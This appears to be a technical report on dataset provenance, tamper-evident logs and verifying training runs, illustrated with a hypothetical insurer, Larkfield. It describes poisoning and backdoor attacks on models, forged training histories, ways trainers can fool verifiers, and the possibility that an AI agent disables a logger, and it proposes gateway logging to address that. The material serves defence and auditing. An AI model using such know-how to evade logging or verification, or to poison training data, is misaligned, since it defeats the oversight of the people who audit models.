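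C2PA recommends credentials for each partition of a dataset, such as the training and test sets. It also notes that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of its training data. Larkfield can usually reproduce that order from the code and the random seed, so it can store those instead of the order itself.

Histories take more space than digests. If Larkfield kept 500 bytes on each record's origin, labeller and cleaning script, the histories would take 0.5 gigabytes, a quarter of the size of the dataset. For 10 billion web documents, they would take 5 terabytes. Most of this is repetition, because thousands of records go through the same steps together. Storing the shared history once per batch, with a short reference in each record, saves most of the space.

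Detailed records also create privacy risks. They can show which labeller made which mistakes, or that a particular person's claim was used to train a model. Larkfield should restrict access to the detailed records and publish only a Merkle root or a manifest's digest.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with provenance. Teams often keep provenance in append-only storage so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. But data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. If the provenance record contains a claimant's name, Larkfield may have to choose between breaking the law and altering the record.

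Larkfield can keep personal data out of the permanent record by storing only a digest of each claim there. Before hashing a claim, the team adds a long random value, as it would to protect Merkle proofs, and stores that value with the claim. When a claimant asks for erasure, the team deletes the claim and the random value, including any copies in backups. Nobody can then use the remaining digest to check a guess about the claim. Larkfield's lawyers would need to decide whether the digest still counts as personal data.

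Keeping a digest for each record makes deletions easier to handle. If Larkfield had only a single digest for file 412, it could not check the other 999 claims against the original reference after removing one. With a Merkle tree over the records, it can still check those 999 against the old root. The team should also save the shortened dataset as a new version, with a signed note that it removed one record on request.

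Nobody can exactly repeat a training run once part of its data is gone. The models trained on the claim still exist, and the team can use the forward trace to list them before deciding whether to retrain.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of open-source tools for web applications. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reports that they were all uploaded within about six minutes. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. All of them carried valid SLSA provenance that named TanStack's real repository and release process.

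An automated job ran code from outsiders, and the attackers used it to plant altered files in a shared cache, where jobs keep files for reuse. When TanStack's genuine release job loaded those files, the attackers' code took the job's temporary credential and used it to publish. The attackers did this without forging the provenance or needing permission to change TanStack's code.

The attack spread to more than 170 packages, some of them used in AI systems. According to Mistral (2026), attackers published malicious versions of the software kits that programs use to call its models. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version collected credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it, and stayed online for about three hours. Mistral traced the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.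 The attackers also compromised guardrails-ai, a Python package for checking language model outputs, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026).

Packages like these can endanger training data even if they never access it. If a Larkfield training job had installed one, an attacker could have obtained the cloud storage password and altered the dataset later.

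Provenance could have exposed the malicious Mistral package for Python. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the project's repository contained no matching version, commit or release run, and that the upload bypassed the normal release process. A user who accepted only packages with provenance from a project's normal release process would have rejected this one, but would still have accepted the TanStack packages.

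### SLSA's explanation

In its account of the attack, SLSA disputes several reports that the TanStack packages had Build L3 provenance. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, automatically generates provenance that reaches only Build L2, which does not require the platform to isolate runs from one another. Build L3 requires that one run cannot plant files in another's cache and that no run can reach the platform's signing secrets. SLSA concludes that a platform meeting those requirements would have prevented this attack.

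SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its conclusion follows from rules it had already published. It also acknowledges that provenance shows which platform ran a job, from which source and with which settings, but cannot show that the code inside the job was the code the developers intended to run. If an attacker's code is running there, the record can be accurate even though the package is malicious. SLSA also does not assess whether a project lets outsiders trigger privileged jobs, which is how the attack began.

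Build L3 also changes whom users have to trust. On GitHub, where TanStack built its packages, developers currently reach that level by using a shared release process instead of writing their own. Whoever controls the shared process could compromise every project that uses it.

### Defences since the attack

On 18 June, GitHub (2026) released a new version of its standard code-fetching tool, which refuses common unsafe ways of running outsiders' contributions with a project's full privileges. Eight days later, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs outsiders can start can no longer write to the main shared cache. Together, these changes block much of the route used against TanStack. They do not meet Build L3, because trusted jobs can still write to a cache that other jobs read.

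SLSA recommends watching for packages published by failed jobs. Both of the TanStack jobs that released malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert could have revealed the attack within minutes. SLSA also suggests that independent parties rebuild packages from source on their own machines. If a build normally gives identical results, a poisoned package will differ from the rebuilt one. This check would be much harder for a model, because training is expensive and often does not give identical weights.

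A second attack, on 1 June, shows why one defence is not enough. Someone using a Red Hat developer's account published more than 30 malicious packages with valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker created temporary branches (separate lines of development within a repository) and put a counterfeit release process on them. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but npm apparently accepted a release from any branch if the process had the expected file name. The report is early, and BoostSecurity inferred npm's settings from what the attacker could do.

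| Defence | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the provenance is valid and names the right repository | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |
| Check that the release came from the main branch | Would not have helped | Would have exposed the packages |
| Isolate runs, as Build L3 requires | Would have blocked the cache attack | Would not have helped, because the attacker wrote the release process |
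| Make a developer approve each release with a second login step | Would probably have stopped the release | Would probably have stopped the release |

npm now offers the approval step, but developers have to turn it on. They can also restrict publishing to protected branches. Larkfield cannot make these choices for its suppliers, but it can write down which repository, branch and release process it expects for each package, and reject anything else.

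For the Red Hat packages, the evidence was public from the start. The provenance record of one malicious package listed a temporary branch that had existed for about a second. npm has since removed the package, but the record remains in Sigstore's public log.

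## Keeping a log that reveals edits

The Red Hat evidence survived because the attacker could not edit Sigstore's public log. Larkfield's internal logs have no such protection. Suppose a storage administrator replaces file 412 with a copy that labels 200 staged collisions "pay". The storage system logs the time and the account. The administrator deletes that entry and, when the nightly check finds the mismatch, suggests that a bad disk caused it.

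No software can stop people who control a machine from deleting what is on it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, note that preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot overwrite, such as a writable CD-ROM or a paper printout. A tamper-evident log lets someone else notice the deletion.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, each entry comes with a digest that covers both the entry and the digest before it:

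*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the administrator edits or deletes entry 3, *C*₃ changes, and so does every later value. An auditor who saved *C*₈ last week can recompute the chain from the entries and will get a different result.

Without that saved value, the chain can't reveal the administrator's edits. Anyone can compute *H*, so the administrator can edit entry 3 and quickly recalculate the hashes from there on. The chain also doesn't show where it should end. If the auditor last saved a value at entry 8, the administrator can still drop or rewrite everything from entry 9 onwards undetected.

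Auditing a chain is also slow because, as Crosby and Wallach note, an auditor needs every entry between two saved values to confirm that the later one extends the earlier one.

### Replacing and erasing keys

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey added secret keys to the chain, so that an intruder who takes over a machine cannot recalculate its older values. The machine starts with a key *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption that the full scheme also provides, the machine does the following for each entry *D*ⱼ:

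- It extends the chain: *Y*ⱼ = *H*(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, *D*ⱼ).
- It computes a message authentication code, a value that only someone with the key can produce: *Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ).
- It derives the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*("Increment Hash", *A*ⱼ), and permanently erases *A*ⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only *A*₅₀₁. Computing *A*₅₀₀ from it would require reversing the hash function, so the intruder cannot forge any of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has *A*₀ and can derive every key needed to check those entries.

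Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no method can protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes two further weaknesses.

The intruder can cut off the end of the log. If entries 480 to 500 record the break-in and the intruder deletes them, the remaining 479 are still valid. The intruder cannot write a new entry 480, because the key for that entry is gone, so the machine will appear to have stopped logging. Larkfield could make such a gap suspicious by having each server log a short "still running" entry every minute. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes a machine's capacity, but 1,440 short entries a day would hardly burden a storage server. Their own solution merges the signatures of all entries into one and erases the separate ones, so nobody can remove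 only the last 21, but checking a single entry then requires checking the whole log.

The other weakness arises when auditors check only the latest code to save time. An intruder can rewrite old entries that the machine has not yet sent elsewhere, rebuild the chain, and use the stolen key to produce a valid code for the newest entry. The older codes no longer match, but only an auditor who checks each of them will notice.

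Journald, the logging program in almost all modern Linux distributions, has a similar feature. If administrators have set up the keys, it can seal its log at regular intervals with a key that it then destroys. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, by Dörre and Ottenhues, reports three flaws that had been in the feature since 2012. An attacker could forge entries for any past time, because the checking tool did not notice when an old entry carried a seal made with a recent key. An attacker could also cut off part of the log, or hide entries from anyone who viewed it through a filter.

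Version 255 of systemd, the software that includes journald, fixed the first two. SUSE, a Linux distributor, rates the truncation flaw as low in severity, partly because an attacker needs high privileges to use it. But sealing is meant to protect the log from attackers with those privileges. Larkfield should therefore test its logs by editing a copy and confirming that the checking tool reports the change.

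Erasing keys protects against an intruder but not against Larkfield's administrator, who could have copied *A*₀ on the first day and could then use it to recompute everything.

### The history tree

Crosby and Wallach assume the log's operator is dishonest from the start. Their history tree is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. The digest of an entry is *H*(0 ‖ *X*ᵢ), and the digest of a pair is *H*(1 ‖ left ‖ right). After each new entry, the operator signs and publishes the root. Auditors save these roots and demand two kinds of proof from the operator.

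Take a log with these eight entries:

1. The team accepts the dataset.
2. A reviewer approves its manifest.
3. The administrator replaces file 412.
4. A training run starts.
5. An engineer changes the learning rate.
6. A second run starts.
7. A coding agent edits the cleaning script.
8. A manager approves the new model for release.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator supplies the entry and the digests of entry 4, of entries 1–2 together, and of entries 5–8 together.

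| Step | The auditor combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 3 alone | Digest of 3 |
| 2 | Digest of 3 with the supplied digest of 4 | Digest of 3–4 |
| 3 | The supplied digest of 1–2 with the digest of 3–4 | Digest of 1–4 |
| 4 | Digest of 1–4 with the supplied digest of 5–8 | Root |

If the result equals the root that the auditor holds, entry 3 is in the log with exactly that wording.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root on Friday, when the log had four entries, so that root is the digest of entries 1–4. On Monday the log has eight entries and a new root. The operator supplies the digest of entries 5–8, and the auditor combines it with Friday's root. If the result matches Monday's root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the administrator removed entry 3 over the weekend, nobody could feasibly find a digest that would produce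 a match.

One digest is enough here because four entries fill exactly half of the tree. If the auditor had saved the root after six entries, the operator would supply the digests of entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor would combine the first two to rebuild the old root, and all three to rebuild the new one.

Inclusion proofs stay short, as with the dataset's Merkle tree. In a log of a billion entries, a proof needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Consistency proofs grow at a similar rate. With a hash chain, a proof for a randomly chosen entry would need half a billion digests on average, or 16 gigabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's tree needed about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain would have needed 800 megabytes. Their 2009 prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than Larkfield would need.

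An inclusion proof does not show that a list is complete. If the auditor asks for every label change, the administrator could leave one out. To prevent this, Crosby and Wallach let the system that submits an entry attach a flag, such as "label change". Every digest above a flagged entry also carries the flag, and the hashes cover the flags. The operator can then skip a branch only by showing that nothing in it has the flag. The same method lets an operator delete entries that have passed their retention date and prove that it deleted nothing else.

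### Showing different histories to different readers

The administrator could also keep two trees, giving Larkfield's security team the one that contains entry 3 and the outside auditor one that omits it. Every proof from either tree is valid against that tree's own root, so neither reader notices anything until they compare roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that something is wrong.

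Readers can compare roots if the operator publishes each one where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper. Readers can also pass the roots they receive to one another, which Crosby and Wallach call gossip. Their guarantee holds if at least one honest auditor receives the roots and demands consistency proofs between them.

Outside organisations called witnesses can make this comparison routinely. A witness keeps the last root it signed for a log, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If Larkfield appoints three witnesses and its readers accept only roots signed by at least two of them, two conflicting histories would need at least four signatures. At least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. A witness stores very little, but it doesn't read the entries, so it won't notice an alarming one.

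A second organisation with a full copy of the log can read its entries and also repair it. In March 2022, the operators of a public log found 370 corrupted entries and retrieved the correct data from a copy at Google, according to *Oak 2022* (2022).

Schneier and Kelsey suggest a cheaper arrangement in which each machine regularly records the other machines' latest chain values in its own log. Larkfield and its contractor could do this every hour. To hide an edit, the administrator would then have to alter the contractor's log as well.

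### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A browser trusts a website's certificate if a recognised certificate authority has signed it. Any authority can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or dishonest authority endangers every website. To make the certificates they issue visible, authorities submit them to the logs, which are built on Merkle trees. Major browsers reject certificates that lack receipts from enough approved logs.

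In September 2015, Google found in the logs a pre-certificate for google.com that it had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version of a certificate that an authority submits to the logs. Thawte, a brand of the authority Symantec, had issued this one, according to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Symantec then published a report disclosing 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and a few minutes of work.

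In a more recent case, Cloudflare failed to notice twelve certificates that an authority called Fina issued without permission between February 2024 and August 2025, for an address that Cloudflare uses for a public internet service. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders and found no evidence of misuse (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, the company said it had too many certificates to review by hand, and its alerts were so noisy that it had not turned them on for every domain. Larkfield should set a few precise alerts, such as one for any write to an approved dataset, and name the person who has to answer them.

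Logs can also fail. In June 2021, an error made a log called Yeti 2022 unusable. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, explains that his monitoring program downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries, computed the root and got a different value from the one the log had signed. He traced the fault to a single flipped bit in the digest of one entry. The operator could not repair it, because that would have required finding a certificate that matched the damaged digest. O'Brien (2021) announced the log's retirement in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*. Users noticed nothing, because each certificate carries receipts from several logs.

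Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In four of the failures, the log signed inconsistent roots, as a dishonest operator's log would, but the known causes were accidents, such as using the same signing key for a real log and a test log. Conflicting roots are therefore a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the operator was dishonest.

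Six other logs gave out receipts for certificates they never added. Ayer recommends that a log return a receipt only after it has signed and stored the new root. He also recommends keeping the tree in numbered, unchanging files called tiles, because databases have caused several failures and recover slowly.

Rekor, the log behind Sigstore, applies the same approach to signatures. An entry typically contains the signed file's digest, the signature and the signer's certificate or public key, but not the file. The signing software receives an inclusion proof and can ship it with the signature, so users can check the proof without contacting the log. Rekor's first version ran on Trillian, which is open-source log software. Trillian adds each record as a new leaf of a Merkle tree, according to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. Version 2 of Rekor, released in 2025, uses tiles.

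Larkfield's entries name staff and claims, so they don't belong in a public log. The company could run a private log and sign its root with Sigstore every hour. Rekor would then hold a public record of each root without revealing the entries.

### FG-Trac: logging every training example

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) apply a tamper-evident log to model training in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*. Their system, FG-Trac, records whether each example went into the training or test set, when the program processed it, and which version of the model was training at the time. It also estimates how strongly each example pushed the model towards or away from particular predictions. FG-Trac combines the entries in a Merkle tree and registers only the root on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers.

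Chen and colleagues measured the overhead on a small image classifier and on a more complex model that predicts autism or ADHD from brain scans and personal details.

| Dataset | Examples | Time per pass without FG-Trac | With FG-Trac | Log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE (brain scans) | 871 | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 (brain scans) | 582 | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.5 GB |

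Accuracy barely changed in any of the tests. The image classifier slowed by less than 2 per cent, which is within the normal variation between passes, but passes over the brain scans took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long. The logs are also large for such small datasets. The log for the photographs takes up at least 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, three passes over Larkfield's million records would produce about 0.6 gigabytes, which is manageable, but one pass over 10 billion web documents would produce 2 terabytes. Chen and colleagues did not test a language model.

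In every FG-Trac run, the roots recomputed from the logs matched those on the blockchain. This shows that the software works when nobody interferes. The FG-Trac paper reports no trial in which someone altered the log, and it acknowledges that the system does not address operators who suppress entries before FG-Trac registers the root.

FG-Trac identifies each person by a plain SHA-256 digest of their user ID. Larkfield would need to add a secret random value to each ID before hashing it, as with Merkle proofs, to stop readers of the log from guessing IDs.

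### Whether a blockchain is needed

Chen and colleagues argue that without the blockchain, FG-Trac would provide "traceability, but not verifiable traceability", because a developer could edit the log after training. Ali and Cassioli also register their roots on a public blockchain. They considered a signed transparency log but preferred a record with no log operator to run or trust.

The argument against using a blockchain is that an outsider needs only a copy of the root that the operator cannot change, and witnesses or an auditor can keep one. Even systems designed for a blockchain can work without it. Oda (2026) designed a blockchain system for companies that sell streams of training data, but writes in *Attestream* that an audited database could keep the same records instead. Ali and Cassioli note that their hashing method does not depend on where the root is stored.

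| | Roots on a public blockchain | Witnessed log |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A fee for every root | No fee per root, but someone has to run the log and the witnesses |
| Delay | Usually seconds to minutes, until the network confirms the transaction | Usually seconds, until enough witnesses have signed |
| Trust | The network, and a reliable way to learn whose wallet registered the root | Enough honest witnesses, and a reliable way to learn their public keys |
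| Privacy | Anyone can see how often a wallet registers roots | Only the witnesses and readers need to see the roots |

In Oda's figures, registering one digest, with its owner and time, cost about $2.11 on Ethereum at assumed prices, or 2 cents on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches. Registering a root every hour for a year would therefore cost about $18,500 on Ethereum or $185 on a rollup. A company might save money by registering roots less often, but the administrator can rewrite any entry that no registered root covers yet. With one root a day, the administrator could rewrite up to 24 hours of entries.

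A blockchain does not remove the need for auditors. Anyone can register any root with Ali and Cassioli's system, so a record proves only that some wallet submitted that root. An administrator who keeps two versions of the log's history could register a root for each. To detect this, readers would have to collect all the roots from Larkfield's wallet and check that each extends the one before, which is what witnesses do. Ali and Cassioli tried their system only on a test network, with one application acting as both owner and verifier.

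Chen and colleagues overstate the need for a blockchain, which makes most sense when many companies share data and cannot agree on an outsider to trust. Larkfield already has an auditor and a contractor who can receive its roots, and using them as witnesses is cheaper and more private.

### What to log, and where the logger should sit

Larkfield's log should cover every event that can change a model's behaviour. Some industries also have legal duties to keep particular records.

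| Event | What the entry should contain | What should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Data write | File name, old and new digests, account | The storage service |
| Label change | Record identifier, old and new labels, account, reason | The database that holds the labels |
| Approval | Digest of the approved artifact, approver's signature | The approval service |
| Training start | Digest of the run's provenance record, account | The program that assigns processors |
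| Configuration change | Old and new values, account | The service that stores the settings |
| Action by an AI agent | Command and result, model version, who set the task, digests of what the agent had read | A gateway between the agent and its tools |

The most important choice is which system writes the log. The cleaning script should not log its own writes, just as a training script should not sign its own provenance record. The storage service is better placed to log them because every write has to pass through it. An agent that can run commands could stop a logger on its own machine, so the gateway that logs its actions should run on a different one. The gateway should also hold the passwords to the storage and the code repository, so that the agent cannot reach either without going through it.

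Each of these systems should immediately send its entries to a log server that none of the storage administrators control. The systems' accounts on that server should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. The systems should also number their entries, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing one.

Certificate Transparency offers a stronger safeguard. Browsers reject certificates that lack a log receipt, so an authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. Larkfield could likewise set its training program to reject any dataset version without an inclusion proof, and its branch offices could reject any model without one. The administrator could still secretly replace file 412, but the training program would not use the replacement.

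The drawback of this rule is that work stops when the log server does. An hour's delay to a training run or a release would do little harm. Ordinary data writes are more urgent, so the storage service could queue numbered entries until the server is back up. The administrator could alter that queue, so it should be short, and a long outage should raise an alarm.

### Missing and false entries

A log cannot show an event that nobody wrote to it. If an administrator removes a disk and edits it on another computer, the edit bypasses the storage service, so the log has no entry for it and every inclusion and consistency proof still passes.

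A log also cannot show that an entry was false from the start. If a reviewer approves a manifest without opening any of the files, the log will still preserve the approval. Oda makes a similar point about Attestream, which requires customers to register each model they train on the data. A customer could instead register a meaningless digest for about $3.50 on Ethereum, and the system would accept it.

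Larkfield needs evidence from outside the log to find missing entries. If the nightly check shows that file 412 has changed and the log contains no write to it, either hardware damaged the file or someone changed it by a route the logger doesn't cover. Comparing the file with a backup will usually show which happened. A bad disk is very unlikely to change "investigate" to "pay" in 200 records and leave everything else readable.

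## Checking that a training run matches its record

A log entry about a training run can also be false from the start. Suppose Larkfield's record for Model A lists Dataset 1, and an insurance regulator asks for evidence. An engineer could have trained the model on a different dataset and put Dataset 1's digest in the record. Or someone could have trained it on Dataset 1 and then, without recording it, trained it briefly on 250 planted claims. Every digest and signature would still be valid, because the only evidence that the listed files produced the weights is the word of whoever ran the job.

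The regulator wants to know that the released weights came from running the listed code on the listed data, from the listed starting point, with no other training before, during or after. Training beforehand is easy to overlook. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who trains on a privately scraped dataset before training on the declared one.

The trainer may have good reasons for secrecy. Larkfield's records, for example, contain claimants' private details. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) predicts that trainers will be unwilling to reveal their data, weights or training settings. The methods below differ mainly in how much the verifier has to see, how much computing they need, and whom the verifier has to trust.

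### Re-running the training

The simplest check is to repeat the whole run and compare the results, but this takes as much computation as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

A verifier can use saved checkpoints to check part of a training run. For example, the verifier loads checkpoint 7, trains on the batches that the record lists for the next segment, and compares the result with checkpoint 8. Each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so the verifier can check a random sample of segments, or check many at once on different machines.

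The verifier usually can't just compare digests of the weights, because the same inputs can give slightly different weights on different hardware. Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total, and different hardware may add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

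| Order | First step | Second step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100 |
| Small numbers first | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, rounded to 101 | 101 |

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units. The order in which it combines their results can depend on the type of GPU, the software version and sometimes the timing. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can slightly change the total. Each difference is tiny, but later steps build on it, so two runs of the same training job drift apart even when nobody has tampered with them. Restarting from a checkpoint limits the drift to the segment between that checkpoint and the next.

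The verifier therefore has to allow some difference. Suppose a weight starts a segment at 0.5000 and is recorded as ending at 0.5200, but the rerun gives 0.5201. The error is 0.0001, or 0.5 per cent of the distance the weight moved. A tolerance of 1 per cent would accept this, but it would also accept a recorded value that a dishonest trainer had changed by the same amount. A tighter tolerance would start to reject honest runs. Real checks apply the same idea to all the weights together.

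Software that forces a fixed order of operations avoids the problem but usually runs more slowly. It also allows another check, in which two or more providers run the same training and compare digests of their checkpoints. If the digests differ, the providers search for the first step where they disagree, halving the range each time, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. A referee then repeats only that step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that this check needs only one honest provider, although the customer has to pay for the training at least twice.

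Since a faulty chip can also cause a large mismatch, the verifier should repeat the segment on a third machine before accusing anyone.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a scheme meant to settle who owns a model by partly re-executing its training. The trainer saves a series of checkpoints and the batches used between them. The verifier reruns some segments and accepts those that end within a set distance of the saved checkpoint. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), the scheme assumes that making a different series of checkpoints for the same final model is at least as hard as training it.

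Later researchers found cheaper ways to make one. Choi and colleagues describe two kinds of attack:

- The attacker chooses a starting point close to the finished model and passes it off as random. Little training is then needed to get from one to the other.
- The attacker chooses the order of the training examples, or adds carefully calculated noise to them, so that each step moves the weights towards the target.

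These attacks undermine claims about training data as well as ownership. If two datasets appear to lead to the same model, a company could deny having trained on a particular person's record and produce a plausible training history without it. So far, researchers have demonstrated such forged histories only for small networks.

The fix is to take these choices away from the trainer. Choi and colleagues require the trainer to commit to the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The regulator could go further by supplying a random number after Larkfield has committed to its dataset, and requiring Larkfield to derive the data order from that number and the dataset's digest. Larkfield fine-tunes a published model, so its starting point is easier to check. If the first checkpoint matches the published digest, Larkfield did no hidden training before it.

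### Testing whether a checkpoint saw the data

Re-executing every segment of a large run takes too much compute. Choi and colleagues added a test that relies on memorisation and needs less compute. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues.

The test compares the model's loss (its prediction error) on a training example with its average loss on text kept out of training. Suppose the average loss on the held-out text is 3.0 at checkpoints 7 and 8, while the loss on one claim falls from 2.9 to 2.6. The gap between the two losses has grown from 0.1 to 0.4, which suggests that the model trained on that claim between the two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

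The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the trainer secretly skipped. By definition, 10 per cent of the held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth for improvement. If the model trained on a segment, far fewer of that segment's examples should fall below the same cutoff. If 4 per cent do, the trainer skipped at most about 40 per cent of the segment (4 ÷ 10). If only 0.5 per cent do, the limit falls to about 5 per cent.

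These tests can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original run, but they require the trainer to show the verifier the data and the checkpoints. They are much better at finding missing data than extra data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can memorise everything on the declared list and still have trained on other data. Choi and colleagues expect to miss changes that affect only a few examples, and a few hundred examples can be enough to create a backdoor.

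*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol does not suit reinforcement learning or continual training on new data, where nobody knows the full dataset in advance. Larkfield would have this problem if it continually retrained its model on feedback from its branch offices.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines re-execution with a statistical test. Before training, a scientist posts a plan that fixes the data, model and settings. During training, the scientist records statistics about each weight update. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), the scientist commits to that epoch's checkpoints by publishing the root of a Merkle tree over them.

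The verifier first does a full training run under the same plan and uses it to train a judge model to detect unusual patterns in the scientist's statistics. The verifier also reruns 10 randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. The segments are chosen after the commitment, so the scientist cannot prepare only those segments.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 2,700 training runs of small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In some runs, the trainer reversed part of the updates, corrupted labels, or skipped the last part of training and invented the record for it.

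| Type of run | Share accepted in the main experiment |
|---|---|
| Honest | 95.6% for one type of network, 100% for the other two |
| Reversed updates or corrupted labels | None |
| Last 10% of steps invented | 31–47% |
| Last 30% of steps invented | 2–4% |
| Last 50% of steps invented | None |

Rerunning the segments accounted for nearly all of the method's ability to detect invented runs. Without the statistical test, the results were the same for two types of network and slightly better for the third. The test can be fooled because the trainer supplies the statistics and can copy them from genuine training. When the trainer did this, none of the detectors were much better than guessing at telling invented runs from honest ones.

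Most of the invented runs that passed did so because the verifier happened to check only genuine segments. The odds are the same as for sampling stored shards. If 10 per cent of the segments are invented, a verifier that checks 10 segments will miss all the invented ones 35 per cent of the time. It needs to check 29 segments for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

One invented run passed because its error was within the tolerance. The verifier drew a segment in which the first 35 of 50 steps were genuine. The rerun differed from the record by 58 per cent of the segment's movement, and the tolerance was 65 per cent. For that type of network, the tolerance ranged from 5 to 84 per cent, partly because its GPU calculations were not exactly repeatable.

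Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because of the verifier's own training run. The total also includes building the judge model and setting the tolerance. Rerunning the 10 segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A team copying this design should probably keep rerunning segments, leave out the judge model, and set the tolerance by repeating a few segments on its own machines.

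Nguyen and colleagues did not build the public ledger for the commitments or test attackers who adapt to the check. They also identify two gaps that a real system would have to close. If the verifier reveals its choices after each epoch, a trainer who has counted 10 of them knows that the rest of the run will not be checked and can be fabricated. The scheme also does not require each segment to start where the previous one ended, so a trainer could submit genuine checkpoints from one run and the finished model from another.

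### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, has been demonstrated on much larger models. At every step, a program on the trainer's machine records a digest of the batch and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and adds them to a signed hash chain. The fingerprint after one step has to match the fingerprint before the next, so an unrecorded step in between would cause a mismatch. The program also repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps to check that the declared batch produces the recorded change.

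The fingerprint is a digest of a small set of weighted sums of the model's weights, and it is quick to compute. Someone could alter the weights without changing those sums, but only by changing many weights at once, which makes the tampering easier to catch when a training step is repeated.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two GPUs, it increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted text when the amount was large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack. It was much better than the memorisation test at finding added text.

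These attacks were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to detect. If 250 undeclared documents were in 250 different steps, repeating 1 per cent of the steps would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. If all 250 were in a single step, the chance would be 1 per cent, although a backdoor planted in one step might be weaker.

The larger concern is that the recording program runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide the signing key, and assume the trainer cannot extract the key or imitate the program. Determined attackers have often defeated this kind of protection. The system is therefore better suited to academic leaderboards, one of its intended uses, than to disputes where the trainer has a lot to gain from cheating.

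### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short values that lock in the hidden numbers. The trainer then answers random questions about the calculation, and has almost no chance of answering them all correctly if the calculation was wrong.

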